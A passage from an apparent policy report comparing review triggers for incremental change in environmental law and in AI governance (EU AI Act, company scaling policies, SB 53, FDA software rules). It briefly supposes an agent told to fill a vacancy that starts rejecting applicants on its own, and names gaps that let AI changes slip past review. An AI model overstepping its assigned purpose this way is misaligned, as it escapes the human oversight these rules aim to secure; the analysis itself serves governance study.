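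The two conditions keep the rule manageable because an agency can leave out a foreseeable but trivial addition and does not have to guess about a major expansion that nobody could predict. The test also covers some growth that the Brussels ruling would miss, such as the university's later phase, which mainly involved using more of an existing building.

California narrowed its law in 2025 without rewriting this test. Two statutes, AB 130 and SB 131, exempted much new housing in built-up areas and several other kinds of project. An exempt project does not need an impact report, so there is no report in which to include its later phases.

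### Whether intent matters

None of these regimes requires a challenger to prove an intention to evade review. Ireland argued that the Commission had to show that developers had abused the Irish thresholds. The CJEU disagreed, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish rules and the Commission did not have to wait for harm. That case was against a government, but the Court took a similar approach to the works in Madrid. The council said it had never meant to avoid the directive, but the criteria the CJEU gave the Spanish judges concerned the works, not the council's motives.

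Andrews addressed the question of motive most directly. She accepted that Tewkesbury's council had not split the development to avoid an assessment and had good reasons to hurry, but held that this was irrelevant because the bridge's connection to the housing was the same whatever the council's motives. In *Laurel Heights*, the university's openness about its plans did not help its case either, because those plans showed that the expansion was foreseeable.

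An intention to build more, as distinct from an intention to evade review, often matters a great deal. The university's stated plans were decisive in *Laurel Heights*, and the council's promise of 826 homes was strong evidence at Ashchurch. The European Commission advises authorities to look at investment plans and technical documents when deciding whether a series of small changes belongs together. A developer with written plans for expansion is therefore easier to challenge than one that expands whenever an opportunity arises.

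The regimes differ in how well they deal with unplanned growth. The Californian test depends on what an agency could foresee when it approved the first phase. If nobody could have foreseen the expansion, the first approval stands and the expansion needs its own review. The approach in the Salzburg case can apply to an earlier phase even if nobody had planned the later one at the time. The Irish ruling goes furthest because it covers the combined effects of developers who may have no connection to one another, although it does so by requiring the government to write better thresholds.

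A drawback of assessing an earlier phase retrospectively is that it may already have been built. The European Commission notes that authorities can suspend or revoke a permission granted without a required assessment. In exceptional cases they may also assess a finished project, but they have to include the harm it has done since completion, so that a developer does not gain by building first.

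## Adding up effects: cumulative assessment and pollution budgets

Two mines with different owners can drain into the same trout stream and still be separate projects under the usual tests for segmentation. Neither mine depends on the other, nobody planned them together, and a regulator can properly review each one alone. The fish are exposed to pollution from both, and a rule against segmentation does not help because nobody has split a project. Before approving the second mine, the regulator needs to know what it would add to the harm that other people have done or are likely to do.

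Environmental law deals with this in two ways. In a cumulative assessment, the regulator describes the combined effects and then decides what to do about them. With a pollution budget, the law limits the total in advance, and the regulator must refuse any project that would push the total over the limit.

### The American definition

CEQ's 1978 regulations defined a cumulative impact as the impact of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out. Such impacts could come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions over time. This definition shaped American practice for decades before CEQ withdrew it in 2025 with the rest of its NEPA regulations.

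In *Delaware Riverkeeper*, the pipeline case, the D.C. Circuit repeated a test from one of its rulings in 2002. A meaningful analysis has to identify five things:

- the area that the proposed project will affect;
- the impacts that the project is likely to have there;
- other past, present, proposed and reasonably foreseeable actions that affect the same area;
- the impacts of those other actions;
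- the overall impact if all of these accumulate.

FERC's assessment of the Northeast Upgrade included a few pages on groundwater, habitat, soils and wildlife, but they covered only that project. FERC dismissed the effects of the other upgrades as temporary and "separated by time and distance". It left out one upgrade because that project was at least 25 miles away. In addition to its ruling on segmentation, the court found this analysis inadequate.

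Unlike the rule against segmentation, the five-part test does not require any link between the projects, so it would also cover a rival company's pipeline through the same forest.

### How to assess cumulative effects

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a non-binding handbook, is the fullest official guide to the method. It recommends starting with whatever might be harmed, such as a fish population or a neighbourhood. An ordinary environmental study starts with the project and traces its effects, which makes it easy to miss other causes of the same harm. The handbook also recommends leaving out trivial effects, because a superficial study of everything would be of little use.

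Next, the analyst sets boundaries by mapping the area the project will affect, listing the resources inside it, and finding how far each resource extends beyond it. The right boundary may be the whole basin for a river, or may include the breeding grounds, migration route and wintering areas for migratory birds. The study may also need to cover a longer period than usual, because a project's effects can fade until they no longer seem significant and still combine with the effects of other projects.

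The analyst then lists the other actions that affect the same resource. In one of CEQ's examples, a company proposes a power plant near a trout spawning area. The analyst should include an existing mine and planned logging, because both affect the spawning area, but leave out a nearby farm, because its sediment enters the river further downstream. Distance is therefore a poor test by itself, which is another reason to doubt FERC's 25 miles.

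Choosing which future actions to include is harder. CEQ found that analysts commonly included only projects that already had funding or an environmental study under way, which left out many likely ones. But including every idea ever proposed would exaggerate the effects. CEQ suggests building several scenarios from what has happened around similar projects elsewhere. This method therefore covers some projects that an agency is only contemplating, which a joint impact statement leaves out under *Kleppe*.

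To establish a baseline, the analyst describes the resource's present condition, how it reached that condition, and how it would probably change without the project. Effects can combine in several ways. Suppose one project would kill 25% of a trout population and another would kill 10%. Simple addition gives a loss of 35%. If the second project kills 10% of the fish that survive the first, the loss is 32.5%. The loss could be much higher if the first project weakens the survivors. Similarly, nutrients and heated water can together cause an algal bloom that removes more oxygen from a river than the two would remove separately. Sometimes effects partly cancel out.

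Finally, the analyst compares the total with what the resource can bear. A river basin that has lost half its wetlands may cope badly with further loss, because the remaining wetlands have to absorb all the floodwater. The exact danger point is often unknown, so the analyst has to rely on past trends or government targets. If the total is too high, the agency should change the project or reduce its effects, and then monitor the results in case the predictions were wrong.

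### Shifting baselines

An assessment can miss past damage if the analyst treats it as part of the background. Suppose a district has 100 hectares of wetland and each new project destroys 5% of what is left. Every developer can truthfully describe the loss as 5%, but after 20 projects about 36 hectares remain. The twentieth project destroys less than two hectares, so it looks smaller than the first, although the wetland is now much scarcer.

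This is a shifting baseline. *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts* (Nelson and Shirley, 2022) explains that in ordinary environmental assessment, the effects of earlier actions may appear only as "context" or existing circumstances. A cumulative assessment separates these effects, at least to some extent, so readers can see how much damage has been done and who caused it. The later impact statements that the Supreme Court relied on in *Kleppe* would include the damage from earlier mines, but would not necessarily identify it as damage.

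CEQ's handbook has an example in which past development has destroyed 78% of a region's original wetlands and a new project would destroy 0.5% of those that remain. Compared with today's wetlands, the loss looks negligible. Together with the other present and future losses in the example, it would leave about 82% of the original wetlands gone. (The handbook gives 95%, but its own percentages do not produce that figure.)

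An earlier baseline solves this problem, but regulators then have to decide how early it should be. Nelson and Shirley point out that choosing between conditions before colonisation and conditions just before the project is partly a judgement about what kind of environment people want. A very early baseline can also make almost every landscape look badly damaged, which does little to help a regulator tell a harmful project from a minor one.

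The available records may determine how far back an assessment can look. Forest cover may be on record for several decades, while water quality measurements often cover a much shorter period. Old images can sometimes extend the record. Researchers compared images of the Jemez Mountains in New Mexico from 1935 and 1981 and found that the total length of roads had grown twelvefold.

### How well agencies do it

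The clearest measurement of American practice is a 1995 study by McCold and Holman, reported by CEQ, which examined 89 environmental assessments that agencies announced in the first half of 1992. Only 35 (39%) mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Eight stated that there would be no cumulative effects. Eighteen assessments, about a fifth of the sample, included some analysis, but it often covered only some of the resources the project would affect.

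These were short assessments, which CEQ considers less rigorous than full impact statements. But agencies were writing about 45,000 short assessments a year and only 450 full statements, so most small projects received only the type of review in which agencies were weakest at adding up effects.

Better methods were also lacking. In 1987 Granholm and colleagues reviewed 90 methods for analysing cumulative effects and looked closely at the 12 most promising, but none met all their criteria. Most of the methods described a problem well but measured it poorly.

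Both studies predate CEQ's handbook, so they cannot show whether it helped. Practice improved somewhat after 1997, but Legal Planet's *NEPA as an environmental back-stop*, a commentary from March 2025, still judges cumulative analysis under NEPA generally inadequate. It attributes this to the amount of information required. An agency has to know about many small sources that perhaps nobody tracks, how their effects interact, and how much each contributes. New technology has made the data easier to collect, but the work remains slow and expensive. The commentary suggests that agencies might do better to study a whole programme or region at once than to repeat the analysis for every project.

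Two months later, *Seven County* gave American agencies less reason to improve by excusing them from studying separate projects, which is most of what a cumulative assessment involves.

Many other countries have adopted the idea. Nelson and Shirley searched the laws of 195 nations and confirmed that 186 had a national law on environmental assessment. Of these, 113 (61%) had a provision on cumulative effects. They also found such provisions in ten international agreements, which bind 102 nations, including 30 whose national laws have none. They probably missed some provisions, because they excluded provincial laws, laws for particular industries and any law that was not available online.

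Only some of the provisions mention foreseeable future actions, and some cover only effects that interact, which could leave out effects that simply add up. In most of the agreements, cumulative effects matter only once an assessment is under way. Some national laws also use them to decide whether a project needs an assessment at all, so a small project can need one because of what others have already done nearby. This arrangement is the most useful for catching small steps, because otherwise a small project could avoid assessment and its cumulative effects would never be considered.

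Nelson and Shirley counted provisions in the text of laws and did not measure how well governments apply them. They expect poor implementation to prevent many of the laws from achieving much.

### A budget for clean air

Even an excellent cumulative assessment may change nothing, because under NEPA an agency can describe serious harm and then approve the project. The US Clean Air Act, by contrast, requires national standards that limit the concentration of certain pollutants in the air. Under those standards alone, places with clean air could become dirtier until they only just met them, so Congress also limited how much worse the air in such places may get.

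The limit starts from a baseline, which is the concentration of a pollutant in an area when the first large new source of it completes a permit application. Later applications do not change the baseline date. The law allows pollution to rise above the baseline by a fixed amount called an increment. Each new source uses up part of the increment, as does growth in small sources.

The table gives the increments from the Illinois General Assembly's *Ambient Air Increments* for two classes of area, in micrograms per cubic metre of air. Class I includes large national parks and wilderness areas, and most other places with clean air are in Class II.

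| Pollutant | Averaged over | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | A year | 1 | 4 |
| | 24 hours | 2 | 9 |
| Particles up to 10 micrometres (PM10) | A year | 4 | 17 |
| | 24 hours | 8 | 30 |
| Sulphur dioxide | A year | 2 | 20 |
| | 24 hours | 5 | 91 |
| | 3 hours | 25 | 512 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | A year | 2.5 | 25 |

There is also a Class III with larger increments, such as 40 micrograms a year for sulphur dioxide. The statute's text on govinfo allows pollution to exceed each short-term increment during one period a year.

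An increment can run out quickly. A permit notice that the Texas Secretary of State published in May 2026 lists 8 of the 9 micrograms allowed for fine particles over 24 hours as consumed. If another plant would add 2 micrograms at the same spot on the same days, the total would be 10, and the regulator could not approve the plant as proposed, even though it would add only a quarter as much as the earlier sources. The company would have to install better controls or arrange for an existing source to pollute less. In an area covered by another Texas notice, published in July, sources had used 6 of the 9 micrograms. The same plant would fit there because it would bring the total to only 8.

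The area in the May notice had used only 1 of the 4 micrograms allowed for the annual average. A regulator who looked only at annual figures would have thought there was plenty of room for more pollution.

Under OpenJurist's *42 USC 7473*, total pollution also may not exceed the national standards, even if part of the increment is left. This cap can be a tighter limit than the increment. *Good News on New Source Review*, by the consultancy ALL4, describes the annual standard for fine particles as very close to the level already in the air. Where that is true, a new plant could bring pollution up to the standard while most of the increment remains unused.

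### What a budget leaves out

A fixed baseline stops pollution from past approvals being counted as background, but it allows most of the pollution that was there when the first application arrived. It also favours early applicants, because an early plant can use most of the increment and leave little for a later one that might be more useful or cleaner.

A budget also needs a quantity that people can measure and add up. Regulators can estimate micrograms of sulphur dioxide with computer models, although the models may be wrong. The character of a neighbourhood and the combined health of a river's wildlife have no similar unit. Analysts have tried to combine unlike effects into a single index, but CEQ warns that changing the assumptions can dramatically alter the result. Agencies therefore usually present the effects separately and use their judgement.

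Even for air pollution, a regional total can hide local harm. Legal Planet notes a long-standing criticism that the Clean Air Act does too little about several polluting plants near the same neighbourhood. Each increment also covers a single pollutant, so a plant can stay within every limit while residents breathe a harmful mixture. A cumulative assessment could reveal these problems, but it would not require anyone to fix them.

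### When a change to a plant needs a permit

The main check of a new source against the increment comes when a company applies for a major permit, which it needs before it builds a large new source or makes a "major modification" to an existing one. To get a permit in an area with clean air, the company must use the best available pollution controls, show that its emissions will not contribute to a breach of the national standards, and go through a public hearing. This can be expensive, so companies have a strong reason to keep each change below the threshold for a major permit.

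The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a two-step test for changes to an existing plant, and restated it when it withdrew a proposed rule (EPA, 2025). At step 1, the company works out whether the project would cause a significant increase in emissions. If so, at step 2 it adds up the plant's other increases and decreases from five years before construction starts until the new emissions begin. This is called netting. A decrease counts only if the regulator can enforce it in practice. The company needs a major permit only if the increase is significant at both steps.

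Step 2 adds up a plant's past increases and reductions only for projects that exceed the threshold at step 1, so it cannot catch a series of small increases. With a threshold of 40 tons a year, a plant could make five separate changes of 30 tons each, raising its emissions by 150 tons a year without ever reaching step 2. Past increases cannot bring a small project into review, even though netting allows past reductions to excuse a large one. The extra pollution would still use up the area's increment, but the regulator might not discover this until someone applied for a major permit.

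The result therefore depends heavily on which changes count as one project. Since 2018, EPA has let companies subtract a project's own decreases at step 1, and it made this method a rule in 2020. Environmental groups challenged the rule, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it on 28 July 2026 in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, reproduced on FindLaw. In the court's example of how a company might get around the permit requirement, a plant makes one change that adds 30 tons, another that adds 60 and a third that removes 25, for a total increase of 65 tons. The threshold is again 40. The table assumes that all three changes fall within the five-year period and that there are no others.

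| How the company groups the changes | Step 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three projects | 30, 60 and −25 | The 60-ton change goes to step 2, where the total of 65 means that it needs a permit |
| The second and third changes as one project | 30 and 35 | No permit |
| All three changes as one project | 65 | The project goes to step 2 and needs a permit |

A company can therefore avoid review by joining changes as well as by splitting them, so a rule that only bans splitting would not be enough. In this example the company has to do both, keeping the first increase separate and attaching the decrease to the second increase.

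EPA treats changes as one project if they are "substantially related". *Final Action Project Aggregation* records that EPA adopted this interpretation in 2009 and later reconsidered it. The interpretation is not binding, and states that run their own permit programmes do not have to follow it. In 2024 EPA proposed to clarify the definition of a project and require better records. It withdrew the proposal in July 2025, partly because it had not found companies grouping changes wrongly in past permit decisions. This is weak evidence that companies group changes correctly, since a company that avoids the permit requirement may leave no permit decision to examine.

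The court accepted EPA's reasons, noting that companies must still follow the legal definitions of a project and a modification, and that EPA could be acting arbitrarily if it ignored its own interpretation. But regulators may lack the records to check whether companies are following those definitions. The federal recordkeeping rule applies only to projects likely to increase emissions by at least half the threshold (half is 20 tons in this example). A plant could add 19 tons five times, for a total of 95, without having to keep those records. State rules for smaller permits may require some records, but the court acknowledged that they will not cover every project.

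The 2020 rule also has no fixed time limit at step 1, so a company can count a reduction it has not yet made. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, has relied on future reductions to build two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without a major permit. For a time, the new turbines and the old units can run together and produce more pollution than before. The court left open whether such a delay could be unlawful in a particular case.

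On 1 July 2026, EPA signed *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), which proposes further changes to its permit rules. The proposal would revise how the public takes part in decisions on smaller permits, which can cover changes that fall below the threshold for a major permit.

An earlier proposal, from 13 May, would let companies without a permit start building any parts of a plant that do not themselves emit pollution, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026). ALL4 reported that EPA's 2026 agenda included final versions of both rules. Under the May proposal, a company could spend heavily on a site before the regulator had checked whether the plant's emissions would fit within the increment. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about the logging road in *Thomas v.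 Peterson*.

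## What current AI rules treat as a change needing review

The owner of a power plant has to know how big a change requires a new permit, which past emissions form the baseline, and whether earlier changes count. A company that changes an AI agent faces the same questions, and also has to know whether a new tool or permission counts as a change. Several laws and company policies call for another review after a change, although legislators did not write the main AI laws with gradual growth in capabilities in mind. These laws and policies differ widely on the four questions.

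### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that acts as a safety component in products such as machinery, and AI intended for certain purposes in eight areas, among them employment, education and law enforcement. Before such a system is sold or used, its provider (usually the developer) must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements for accuracy, data quality, human oversight and other matters. For most of the eight areas, the provider does this itself.

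The provider needs a new assessment if the system undergoes a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, divides the definition in Article 3(23) into two conditions, both of which must be met. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system then counts as a new one, although under the EU's general guidance on product rules the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

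CERRE lists new functions that let a system use external tools and work more autonomously as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Its other examples include revised system prompts, replaced safety filters and new arrangements for human oversight. Because human oversight is one of the Act's requirements, a company that stops asking an employee to approve each action may be making a substantial modification even if it doesn't change the software.

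The baseline is the initial assessment, and it does not move with each update. It is less clear whether small changes add up, because the definition refers to "a change" and the Act has no rule for combining several. A regulator could compare the current system with the one the provider assessed, which would count every change since then. It could also look only at the latest update and find that it affects very little.

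CERRE recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the rule, because developers might otherwise avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. It recognises that this could make the rule ineffective, so it suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would create extra work. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or gave input to the series that includes CERRE's paper. Companies like these benefit from a narrow rule, so the paper's concern about accumulated updates is more persuasive than the same point from a campaigner for strict regulation.

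The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments apply from 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the deadline for systems in the eight areas moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products covered by EU safety law has until 2028.

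Providers also lack official guidance on which updates are routine and which are substantial modifications. The European Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on substantial modification, but CERRE described them as forthcoming in June 2026. By then, the Commission had published separate draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

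### A recruitment tool and four smaller changes

CERRE applies the definition of substantial modification to a hypothetical case. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and the vendor has assessed it for that purpose. Later the retailer's HR department also uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, because the purpose, the data and the functions have all changed.

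The paper then gives four variants in which less changes:

- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises, with the same data and functions.
- It retrains the system regularly on the last 12 months of applications, which may slightly shift how well the system works for different demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
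- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

CERRE does not give a definite answer for any of the four cases. The third affects who gets interviews, but it is especially easy to miss because neither the code nor the training data changes. The answer for the fourth depends largely on whether the vendor planned for a new model in its first assessment.

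Suppose the retailer and the vendor made all four changes within a year, and there was a good argument that each one was routine. The system would then be using a different model, retrained and with new scoring weights, to choose candidates for jobs that nobody had in mind when the vendor assessed the original. If each change were judged separately, the system could reach that point without a new assessment. A regulator who compared the final system with the original could much more easily argue that it needed one.

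The exception for planned changes gives the provider some control over which changes need review. CERRE says a provider can choose how broadly to define its first assessment. If it assesses the system for all jobs and for several possible models, later changes of those kinds are already covered. This can benefit the public, because the provider has to consider the whole range of changes at the start. California's Supreme Court similarly required a university to assess the later use of its whole building. But a provider could also describe future changes so loosely that the assessment covers almost anything while testing very little. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act requires the provider to determine the changes in advance and record them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that these changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

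Clearer criteria would help with borderline cases. CERRE suggests borrowing the method in draft guidance for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has an almost identical definition of substantial modification. The guidance has companies ask whether a software update introduces a new route for attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. These questions suit agents well. Web browsing, for example, opens a new route for attackers even though it scored only 5 in the invoice example.

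### Assistants that nobody assessed

The substantial modification test would not apply to most office agents. Paying suppliers is not one of the Act's high-risk purposes, so the company with the invoice agent would probably have no conformity assessment to redo and could make all eight changes without triggering this part of the Act.

General-purpose systems have a related problem, which CERRE describes as the lack of an anchoring reference point. A chat assistant that can help with almost anything has no single intended purpose and no initial conformity assessment, so it has no assessed baseline to measure changes against. The Act does apply if someone changes such a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A company that builds a tool on the assistant to filter job applications has clearly done this and takes on a provider's duties.

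It is less clear what happens if the company gives the assistant to all its staff. HR staff may begin by asking it to summarise CVs, and some may later ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. They still rank the candidates themselves but rely on the assistant more and more, although nobody has decided to introduce an AI recruitment system. The Act also allows a provider to classify a system as not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task, and summarising CVs could qualify. CERRE warns that a low threshold for such cases would turn a great many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems.

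Agents make this harder still. If its supplier adds planning and external tool use, the assistant may enter a high-risk area while pursuing a broader goal. For example, an agent told to fill a vacancy quickly might start rejecting applicants. The Act relies on a purpose chosen by a person, which CERRE considers a poor fit for a system whose purpose in practice emerges from its own behaviour.

### One third of the original computing power

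The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the language models inside most agents. A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new one. The Act does not define how big the modification has to be, but under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), it must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rough guide, a modification qualifies if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

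If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a standard threshold. For models with systemic risk, the standard threshold is 10^25 operations, so a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. Its *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to spare most developers who build on existing models, and that a company whose modification exceeds it has to document only the modification. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

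The guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications count together toward the threshold. Suppose training the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 3 × 10^24. If a company fine-tunes the model four times, using 10^24 operations each time, each round is below the threshold, but the total of 4 × 10^24 is above it. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the international law firm Orrick, notes this gap and advises companies to keep track of their modifications in case the Commission counts them together. There are some grounds for this caution, because the Commission uses the cumulative computing power spent on training when it decides whether a model is powerful enough to present systemic risk.

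For agents, measuring changes by training compute is a bigger weakness. Connecting a model to a browser or a bank account uses no training compute, so seven of the eight changes to the invoice agent would score zero. The eighth, switching to a newer model, would also score zero for the company because the supplier trained it. Training compute can mislead even for changes to the model itself, since a short round of fine-tuning is sometimes enough to remove a model's safeguards.

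The test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. If the original provider develops the model further, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. The update is therefore not assessed as a new model, but the provider must keep its documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risk.

### A safety report that has to stay true

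The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in more detail what that continuing assessment involves. The code is voluntary and was drafted for companies whose models present systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the code carries out a full risk assessment and gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation.

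The code's possible grounds for a new assessment include material changes in what the model can do through further training, "access to additional tools" or more computing power while it runs. They also include material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. This is the clearest recognition in the EU's AI rules that a model can need another review because of what someone has connected to it. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

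Changes are measured against the explanation in the last report, so successive small changes should count together. A company could still argue each time that nothing "material" has happened, but the code limits how long it can do this. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months unless the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access are all unchanged since the last one. This requirement also doesn't apply if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

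Samwald and colleagues also provide for lighter tests between full assessments. The company chooses trigger points in advance, based for example on time, training compute or the tools a model can use, and runs these tests whenever it reaches one. If the results are worrying, it carries out a broader assessment.

The code covers a small number of model developers. It requires them to consider software that they can foresee being used with the model, but it does not apply to the companies that build or use agents. A developer might assess the general risk of letting its model make payments without ever learning that a particular customer has allowed it to make them overnight.

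### Anthropic's change from a growth limit to a calendar

AI companies began writing their own review rules before most of these laws existed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had one of the clearest rules for accumulated change. The company first quickly checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If the model met either of two criteria for this, the company did a new comprehensive assessment.

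The first was a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods, so a method that makes training twice as efficient counts the same as doubling the computing power. Each model was compared with the last fully assessed one, so small improvements accumulated. Three successive improvements of 1.5 times each would come to about 3.4 times, and a fourth would bring the total to about 5.1 and trigger an assessment.

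The second trigger for review was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. Anthropic measured these in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. This is a crude way to add up different kinds of changes, but it stops a company from overlooking them indefinitely by rating each one as tiny.

The interval between evaluations was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that it completed one set of evaluations three days late and extended the interval in October 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. A shorter interval limits how much can change between reviews but gives reviewers less time to do them well.

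Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not its models have improved by a particular amount. Each report covers all publicly released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those covered before. The reports must always include internal models that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

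Unlike a threshold, a fixed review schedule catches accumulated change of every kind without anyone having to score the individual steps. The report must also discuss noteworthy changes in Anthropic's safeguards since the previous report. However, at the growth rate METR measured in early 2026, the length of task that models can complete would roughly triple between two reports six months apart.

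Under the policy, Anthropic therefore also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model may pose significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The models already analysed are the baseline, so several unanalysed improvements would in principle count together. But a system card, the document a company publishes about a new model, can also count as a public analysis. If every small release comes with its own card, the baseline moves forward each time, and the releases may never trigger a separate analysis. The next Risk Report would still cover the resulting model.

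These reports also come too late to serve as a full review, because Anthropic does not publish a new one with each release. If it starts using a significantly riskier model internally between reports, the next report discusses how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Outsiders can then criticise the company, but only after the model is in use.

The policy also does not treat a new tool or permission as a trigger in itself. One of Anthropic's risk categories covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, but someone at Anthropic would have to judge that a model's wider access had made it significantly riskier. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. External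 review is compulsory only when the trust that helps govern Anthropic requests it, or when a report covers a model able to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the public version omits important information.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other leading developers have also moved away from numerical triggers. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

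The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework instead lists the cases that need evaluation. They include new frontier models, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. They also include a significant change in how OpenAI makes an existing model available, such as a major new feature, if its earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Like the EU's code of practice, this last item measures change against an existing report and can cover tools as well as training.

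The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This leaves unclear whether a later version is compared with the previous release or with the last version that Google DeepMind assessed. The same distinction mattered in the simulations of medical software, where comparing each update only with its predecessor allowed performance to decline. Access to new tools would count if it gave the model meaningful new capabilities, but the wording fits changes to a model more naturally than changes to a customer's permissions.

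The older numerical triggers were also flawed, because effective compute is hard to estimate and a number chosen in 2023 may make little sense for later training methods. But an outsider could at least ask whether a company had passed a fourfold or sixfold increase. It is much harder to prove that a company was wrong to call an improvement immaterial.

### California and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report.

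The law does not define a substantial modification, but requires each large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it decides when it has modified a model enough to require a report. The developer therefore chooses the baseline and decides whether small changes add up and whether new tools count. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report for California helped to shape the law, had warned against such an arrangement. Publication offers some protection because the state can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, but a developer can comply by publishing a weak test and following it.

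Two other parts of SB 53 deal better with small changes that add up. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot stay below it by training a model in stages. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not anyone has noticed a substantial change.

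Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three main proposals. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement would cover capabilities added after release only if the law treated an updated model as a new one.

Another proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, a power that none of the other rules includes. Such a limit applies to total growth over a period, so a company would gain nothing by dividing an improvement into smaller ones. It resembles the Clean Air Act's increments, but regulators would have to choose a measure of capability that developers could not easily game. Companies could also still give an existing model more permissions under such a limit. Most of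 the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with successive software updates for much longer. Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. After the FDA clears a device, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use.

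In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017), the FDA says that a manufacturer should compare each changed device with the most recently cleared version, rather than with the version just before the change. If the manufacturer makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together. It can make many small changes without a new submission, but it has to submit one once the device as a whole differs enough from the cleared version. It also has to record the changes it decided not to submit.

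The manufacturer compares the present device with the last cleared one, so it considers the total change without having to work out how much each update contributed. But the manufacturer makes this comparison itself, and the FDA may see its reasoning only at an inspection. Each new clearance also resets the baseline, which leaves some room for bio-creep, the gradual loss of quality through a series of acceptable comparisons.

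AI created a practical problem for this system, because a manufacturer might want to retrain its software every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. Feng and colleagues had studied this idea in their simulations.

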